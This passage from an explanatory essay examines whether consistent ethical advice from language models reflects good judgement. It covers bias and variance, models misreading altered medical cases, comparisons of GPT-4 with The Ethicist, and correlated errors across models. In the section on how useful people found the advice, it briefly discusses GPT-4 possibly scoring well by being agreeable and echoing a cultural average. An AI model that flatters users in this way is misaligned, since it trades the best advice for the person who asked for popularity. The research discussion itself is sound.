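These percentages describe choices across all the dilemmas, so they don't show whether the models agreed more or less on any one of them. The prompts also emphasised ethics, feasibility and resolving conflict, which may have made compromises more attractive. Choi and colleagues used five differently worded prompts, shuffled the options, and kept each model's majority choice. This is a sensible way to find a model's usual preference, but it hides how often the wording changed the answer.

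### Whether newer models are steadier

Most of the dramatic reversals come from older models, and some evidence suggests that newer ones are steadier. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly gave the same recommendations when Chandak and colleagues paraphrased the clinical cases. The lottery preference in Hosseini and colleagues' study also persisted through most changes of label, in a test that included GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

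But paraphrasing is a fairly weak test. Chandak and colleagues didn't reverse the question so that "no" meant the opposite, or offer a compromise. Those changes are more like the ones that changed the older models' answers. The drop from 83% to 64% in the lottery study shows that the format of a session can still matter a good deal in 2026.

It is also unclear how steady professionals' answers would be if the wording changed. The people whose answers held up in Cheung and colleagues' experiments were members of the public, and the physicians in Chandak and colleagues' study saw only one wording of each case. The physicians' disagreement might shrink or grow if they answered several versions, as the models did.

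## What low spread shows about the quality of judgement

Suppose Ruth's company has to estimate what the layoffs will cost, and the accounts will show the true figure a year later. A finance manager's estimates are $2,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of $10,000. A language model's estimates are $9,000 too high on average, with a standard deviation of only $1,000. These invented numbers show how much low spread is worth when a question has a right answer.

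A common measure of accuracy is the mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value. It splits into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the average estimate and the true value, and variance is the square of the standard deviation.

| Who estimates | Bias | Standard deviation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
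| One manager | 2 | 10 | 104 |
| The model, asked once | 9 | 1 | 82 |
| The model, average of ten answers | 9 | 0.3 | 81.1 |
| Two managers, averaged | 2 | 7.1 | 54 |
| Ten managers, averaged | 2 | 3.2 | 14 |

The model is more accurate than a single manager because its low variance more than makes up for its bias. But it is less accurate than the average of just two managers who estimate independently. Averaging n independent estimates divides the variance by n but doesn't change the bias. This greatly reduces the managers' error, which is mostly variance, but barely reduces the model's.

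With a bias of 3 instead of 9, the model would have an error of 10, which is lower than even the panel of ten's. Low spread is therefore an advantage, but we can't tell from it how large the bias is. In the auction study by Feng and colleagues, for example, the models' prices varied less than people's but were further from the best price on average.

### Why a dilemma doesn't allow this calculation

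No record will ever show whether Ruth should have warned Tom. Without a true value to compare it with, nobody can calculate the bias of her chatbot's advice, so the spread is the only part of the formula that can be measured.

A researcher could use the majority answer of a professional panel as the true value, but the score would then measure agreement with the majority, which is worth knowing but isn't the same as good judgement. If eleven of twenty experienced managers advise silence, a chatbot that always advises silence would get full marks and the other nine managers would get none. If two of the eleven changed their minds, the chatbot would get no marks for the same answer.

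Averaging doesn't work for ethical dilemmas either. Estimates of 480 and 520 average to 500, but there is no useful halfway point between telling Tom to wait and saying nothing. The managers could vote, but voting cancels out mistakes only if each voter is more likely to be right than wrong, which again assumes there is a right answer.

The dilemma about Tom may have a right answer that nobody has been able to demonstrate. If so, a chatbot that always gives the same advice is either always right or always wrong, and its consistency doesn't show which.

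Low spread may still be good, whichever answer is better, because it means treating people alike. We can also test part of an answer's quality without knowing which answer is best. Advice would be bad if it recommended lying to Tom, overlooked Ruth's promise, or got the facts of her situation wrong.

### Telling noise from a difference in values

Whether the managers' disagreement is a fault depends on its cause. One way to find out is to ask the same managers again once they have had time to forget the case. Let P be the chance that two different managers give the same answer, and R the chance that one manager gives the same answer twice. For a question with two options,

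stable share of the disagreement = (R − P) / (1 − P)

Suppose 55% of managers' answers favour silence, so P is 0.55² + 0.45², or 0.505. If every manager has a firm view, R is 1 and all the disagreement is stable. If every manager is undecided and advises silence 55% of the time, R is also 0.505 and the stable share is 0. The managers would still split about 11 to 9 on any given day, even though they all had the same tendency. If R were 0.85, about 70% of the disagreement would be stable.

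Without a retest, R is unknown for physicians, but P is about 0.62 for the panel in the study by Chandak and colleagues. If those physicians changed 6% to 20% of their answers, as Keswani and colleagues' volunteers did, between 47% and 84% of their disagreement would be stable. The range is wide, and physicians may be steadier than volunteers, but it suggests that neither noise nor lasting differences could be ignored.

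Stable differences can come from mistaken beliefs as well as from values. A manager who wrongly believes that the law forbids her to say anything to Tom will give the same answer every time. It helps to check whether a person's answers to many different cases follow consistent priorities, as Chandak and colleagues did with their value profiles. If the 25 physicians had answered at random, only about one profile would have differed significantly from equal weights, but 11 did. At least some of the disagreement therefore reflects consistent priorities. The other 14 physicians may have weighed the values about equally, or fifty answers may have been too few to detect their priorities.

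Asking physicians what they value wouldn't be a good substitute. Chandak and colleagues cite earlier research in which physicians' stated priorities differed from their clinical decisions, much as language models' do. They also note that the usual framework of medical ethics deliberately doesn't rank its four principles. Two physicians can therefore both follow it even if one consistently puts the patient's wishes first and the other puts avoiding harm first.

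*The Context Sensitivity Paradox* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, tries to separate the sources of variation in a single experiment. It compares 300 organisational leaders with three models that are now old, using workplace dilemmas described in different ways. In one layoff case, some versions mention 50 employees in a division, while others mention Maria Rodriguez, a long-serving employee, and 49 colleagues. The preprint estimates that details like these account for 22–24% of the variation in answers and that arbitrary variation accounts for 32–34%.

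The distinction is useful because philosophers disagree about whether such details should matter. On one view, a name shouldn't affect the decision, so a leader who spares Maria's division but not an anonymous one is biased. On another, someone who knows who will lose their job understands the decision better, so a good deal of the variation that counts as noise on the first view could be justified.

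The preprint's main comparison uses a temperature of 0.7, which was chosen after the results had shown that models at this setting varied about as much as people (0.41 against 0.42 on the preprint's own scale). At 0.3 the models varied much less (0.26), and at 1.0 they varied more (0.49). The preprint openly describes the match as a result of calibration, so it is not evidence that models naturally vary as much as leaders.

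The description of the design is also inconsistent. Each leader reportedly saw only one version of each of the 15 basic dilemmas, yet answered 20 scenarios. If no leader answered the same basic dilemma twice, the experiment couldn't distinguish arbitrary variation in a leader's own answers from lasting differences between leaders.

Discussion among professionals could help show how much of their disagreement is noise. Each manager would answer Tom's case privately, hear the others' reasons, and then answer privately again. A manager who had forgotten Ruth's promise might change her answer, while one who remembered it but thought Tom's debt mattered more would probably keep hers. But agreement after a discussion doesn't prove that the earlier disagreement was noise, because people also give way to senior colleagues or get tired of arguing. Giving the managers a similar case a few weeks later,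 without discussion, would help show whether the arguments had persuaded them.

Sometimes discussion would clarify a disagreement without ending it. The Polish disability assessors, for example, might realise that they define basic life needs differently, but someone would still have to choose a definition.

### Advice about a refusal that never happened

A model can answer consistently because it matches a case to a familiar one and repeats the familiar answer. *Pitfalls of Large Language Models in Medical Ethics Reasoning* (2025), by Soffer, Sorin, Nadkarni and Klang, tested this by giving several commercial models altered versions of well-known cases and puzzles, according to a release from Mount Sinai.

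In one well-known case, religious parents refuse a life-saving blood transfusion for their child. When researchers changed the case so that the parents had already consented, many models still recommended overriding their refusal.

They also altered an old riddle in which a boy and his father have a car accident, and the surgeon at the hospital says, "I can't operate on this boy. He's my son!" The riddle works because people often don't consider that the surgeon may be his mother. The altered version explicitly identified the surgeon as the boy's father, but some models still answered that the surgeon was his mother.

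These are plain errors, not defensible answers to a dilemma. The transfusion case stopped being a dilemma once the parents agreed. If several models made the same mistake about it every time, a study of answer spread would record perfect agreement.

A forced choice might also have hidden the mistake. If the options had been to give or withhold the transfusion, a model that recommended overriding the parents would have chosen to give it, which is right. Only its explanation would have revealed that it had misread the case. This matters in a hospital because a doctor who relied on the explanation might start preparing legal action against cooperative parents.

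The release doesn't report how many models failed, how often, or whether they would have failed again on a second attempt, and it includes no human answers. Clinicians who know the original case well might skim the new one and make the same mistake, and the idea for the test came from Daniel Kahneman's work on quick, intuitive thinking in people. The result shows that agreement can come from a shared misreading, but not how common this is.

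The transfusion case also makes it more plausible that some models in Chandak and colleagues' study kept their recommendation because they overlooked that a consideration had been reversed. But the cases in that study were new, so the models had no famous version to fall back on and may have overlooked changes less often.

### How useful people found the advice

Another approach is to ask people to judge the advice itself. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) compared GPT-4's advice with that of Kwame Anthony Appiah, the philosopher who writes the New York Times column The Ethicist. It used 20 readers' questions published between May and August 2023, after the model's training had ended. In one, a man has hidden from his spouse a trust fund that pays him $25,000 a month. In another, which resembles Ruth's problem, a volunteer wants to tell a 100-year-old woman that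 she faces eviction from her lifelong home.

GPT-4 wrote one reply to each question. Terwiesch and Meincke gave it an example of Appiah's writing so that differences in style would matter less. The raters were online volunteers, MBA students, and a panel of 18 experts (13 academics, four pastors and a rabbi). Some raters saw a single reply and scored its usefulness from 1 to 7, imagining that they faced the dilemma themselves. Others saw both GPT-4's reply and Appiah's, without being told who had written them, and picked the more useful one.

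| Raters | Chose GPT-4 | Chose Appiah |
|---|---|---|
| Online volunteers | 311 (60%) | 206 (40%) |
| MBA students | 135 (51%) | 128 (49%) |
| Experts | 61 (55%) | 49 (45%) |

Only the volunteers' preference was statistically significant. The experts who scored single replies gave Appiah an average of 4.94 and GPT-4 an average of 4.92.

The experts' choices don't prove that the two sets of advice were equally good. Only about a dozen experts made the 110 choices, roughly ten each, so the choices contain less information than if 110 different experts had made one each. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026), in *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, analyse the same data with a method that allows for this. Converted into percentages, their 95% interval for the experts' preference for GPT-4 runs from about 34% to 75%. Experts in general could therefore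 fairly strongly prefer either adviser.

Combining the usefulness scores from all three groups gives a more precise comparison. Meincke and colleagues' interval for the difference runs from 0.26 points in Appiah's favour to 0.48 points in GPT-4's. On a seven-point scale, this rules out a large difference in how useful people found the advice, but most of the scores came from volunteers and students.

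Usefulness is also a vague standard. Terwiesch and Meincke acknowledge that some raters may have valued practical suggestions and others compassion, and that averaging the scores penalises controversial advice. A person facing a hard decision might learn more from two replies that score 1 and 7 than from a single reply that scores 5, since they can easily ignore the bad one.

They also suspect that GPT-4 scored well partly because its training taught it to be agreeable. Appiah similarly attributed the result to the model's persuasiveness and to its having found a "cultural average", according to Knowledge at Wharton. If he is right, staying close to that average could make a model's advice both uniform and popular. Advice close to what most people already think will rarely offend anyone, so it will get good average scores whether or not it is the best advice for the person who asked. High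 scores therefore can't show that the uniformity comes from good judgement.

The study didn't measure uniformity, because GPT-4 answered each question only once. Another reply to the same question might have scored just as well and recommended something different.

Dillion et al. ran a larger study with a later model, GPT-4o. The Decoder reports that 900 participants rated advice on 50 dilemmas and preferred GPT-4o's to Appiah's on almost every measure. Meincke and colleagues caution that some of the columns were published during the period covered by GPT-4o's training data, so the model may have been trained on some of Appiah's answers. Their own questions avoided this problem, although GPT-4's training data probably included some of his earlier work.

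### Noticing what matters

Readers who write to a columnist have already decided which facts to include, but a manager usually has to work out for herself which parts of a conversation matter morally. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models can do this too.

Six models and a group of volunteers listed the morally relevant features of a case, said how important each one was and why, reached an overall judgement, and identified any further information they would need. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 new volunteers then compared pairs of answers and chose the better one on each of the five tasks.

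The first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. For the second, Kilov and colleagues chose 12 cases from an unpublished collection, removed morally loaded words and buried the relevant features among irrelevant details. They also added answers from professional philosophers.

To analyse the comparisons, they gave each respondent a score, β, such that

chance that A's answer beats B's = 1 / (1 + exp(βB − βA))

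The volunteers' score is set to 0, so a model that scores 0.33 would win about 58% of its comparisons with them. The table converts the significant scores for identifying relevant features into percentages in the same way.

| Model | Familiar cases: chance of beating a volunteer's answer | New cases: chance of beating a volunteer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | No significant difference |
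| o1 | 56% | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | 45% |

No model did significantly worse than the volunteers on any of the five tasks when the cases were familiar. On new cases, three of the six models were worse at finding what mattered, and two of those were also worse at judging how important it was. The models still did about as well as the volunteers at giving reasons and reaching a conclusion, and Gemini was better than the volunteers at identifying missing information.

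These models are old, but the pattern fits the transfusion case, where models seemed to rely on what was familiar. The pattern also shows why consistency on a well-written dilemma may be a poor guide to how models perform in practice. If Ruth tells her chatbot about Tom's new house, her commute and the office party, and it overlooks her promise all ten times she asks, she will get the same poor advice each time.

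Kilov and colleagues used each model's first reply but picked the best of four to six volunteers' answers for each case, so the models would presumably have done better against a typical volunteer in both experiments. The second experiment also used different volunteers and mostly different judges, so some of the reversal could be due to better human answers rather than harder cases.

It is also unclear how well the judges could recognise good moral reasoning. On average, about 73% of the judges in a comparison chose the same answer, but with eight to twelve judges, random choices would put about 61% to 64% on the same side. The judges also rated the philosophers no higher than the volunteers on any task. Philosophers may not be better at everyday moral problems, or lay judges may not notice when they are. Having philosophers judge the answers as well would help tell these explanations apart,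 though they might just prefer answers that sound like their own.

### What agreement between models adds

Language models often share training data and methods, so they may also share mistakes. If someone doubts a chatbot's advice and gets the same answer from four others, that agreement is less reassuring than it would be if each had reached its answer independently.

For numerical estimates, the loss of information is easy to calculate. If n estimates have the same variance and every pair of errors has a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

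n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent estimates. With five models and a correlation of 0.6, this is 5/3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more models helps very little, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ, or about 1.7 here. The same formula applies to professionals. If the ten finance managers had all learned from the same faulty spreadsheet, their average would be much less accurate than the table suggests.

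A yes-or-no question needs a different calculation. Suppose a question has a right answer and each of five models gets it right 70% of the time. If the models are independent and all agree, the chance they are right is about 99%. Now suppose that on 60% of questions they all give the same familiar answer, which is also right 70% of the time, and on the rest they judge independently. The correlation between their errors is then 0.6, and a unanimous answer has about a 73% chance of being right, compared with 70% for a single model, so Ruth would have learned hardly anything from the four extra chatbots.

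In this example, a 4–1 majority would be right about 93% of the time, more often than a unanimous answer. A split shows that the models didn't all default to the familiar answer, so their votes are independent evidence. The example shows why unanimous agreement can be weak evidence, though real models don't switch so neatly between copying and independence, and disagreement isn't always a good sign.

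Mugu and colleagues' study of patient autonomy allows a rough estimate of the correlation in medical ethics. With the original prompts, the three models matched the physicians' majority answer on 25 of the 44 cases on average. If their departures from the majority had been independent, two models would have agreed with each other on about 51% of the cases. The kappa of 0.73 between models implies that they agreed on roughly 86%. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.7 between their departures, so the three models would provide about as much evidence as 1.25 independent ones.

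The estimate is based on taking the physicians' majority answer as correct, which is reasonable only because most of these cases had fairly settled answers. Some of the correlation may come from the original prompts or from how the researchers counted missing answers. A shared error may therefore have a simple cause and be easy to fix, but only after someone who knows the right answer notices it.

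In Tom's case, it is doubtful whether an answer can even be called an error. Five chatbots that advise silence might all have learned the same caution about confidential information, and Ruth could reasonably disagree with it. She would learn from their agreement what models tend to recommend, but she would still have to consider the reasons.

### When many professionals ask one model

People who see a model's answers can develop the same problem. Suppose the ten finance managers all see the model's estimate of the layoff costs and each moves halfway towards it. Their average bias rises from 2 to 5.5, but their estimates vary much less. Each manager's mean squared error falls from 104 to 55.5, which is also lower than the model's.

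The error in the company's combined estimate, the average of all ten managers' estimates, rises from 14 to 33, because every manager has taken on part of the same bias and averaging can't remove it. Each manager could truthfully report that the model had improved her estimates, even though the combined estimate had become less accurate. The result depends on the direction of the biases. If the model's estimates had been 9 too low instead of 9 too high, the two biases would have partly cancelled out, and the error in the combined estimate would have risen only to 15.

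Professionals who consult the same chatbot about a dilemma can look more united than they are. If three of the nine managers who would have warned Tom defer to a chatbot that advises silence, the split changes from 11–9 to 14–6, and pairwise agreement rises from 47.9% to 55.8%. Ruth might then ask a colleague for a second opinion and hear the chatbot's advice again. Unless the colleague mentions where the advice came from, Ruth will probably take it as independent support.

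People seem to follow moral advice from AI even when they say they don't trust it much. *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026) reports that 6,896 participants in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisers more than AI ones, but still tended to shift their judgements towards the AI's advice, especially when it was based on duties rather than consequences. Such shifts should bring people's answers closer together if everyone gets the same advice, but may not if different models give different advice. The finding is about the direction in which people moved, so it doesn't directly measure convergence, and professionals may hold on to their own answers more firmly.

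People's reluctance to consult a model may not last. In the main experiment by Meincke and colleagues, 642 online participants considered dilemmas from The Ethicist. Before seeing any advice, they said they would prefer a human expert to ChatGPT 72.6% of the time. Participants who saw both replies with labels showing who wrote each one preferred the human's 53.2% of the time. Without the labels, this fell to 46.3%.

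Meincke and colleagues conclude that people become less averse to AI advice once they see how good it is. The drop from 72.6% to 53.2% probably overstates this change, because the first group said whom they would rather ask, while the others said which reply was more useful. Someone might find ChatGPT's reply more useful and still prefer to ask a person. The effect of the labels is clearer, because both groups that saw the replies answered the same question. Knowing the source raised the human's share by about seven percentage points.

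A single model can present several opinions. Terwiesch told Knowledge at Wharton that people could ask it how a liberal, a conservative or the pope would approach their problem. Ruth could ask for the best arguments for warning Tom and for staying silent. But she would have to think to ask, and a manager who only wants a quick answer will probably take the model's usual recommendation.

It also matters whether people record their own answers before they consult the model. If the ten finance managers wrote down their estimates first and the company then averaged in the model's as an eleventh, the mean squared error would be about 15, compared with 33 when the managers saw the model's estimate beforehand. No such error can be calculated in Tom's case, but if the managers recorded their answers before they opened the chatbot, the company would at least know that they had split 11 to 9.
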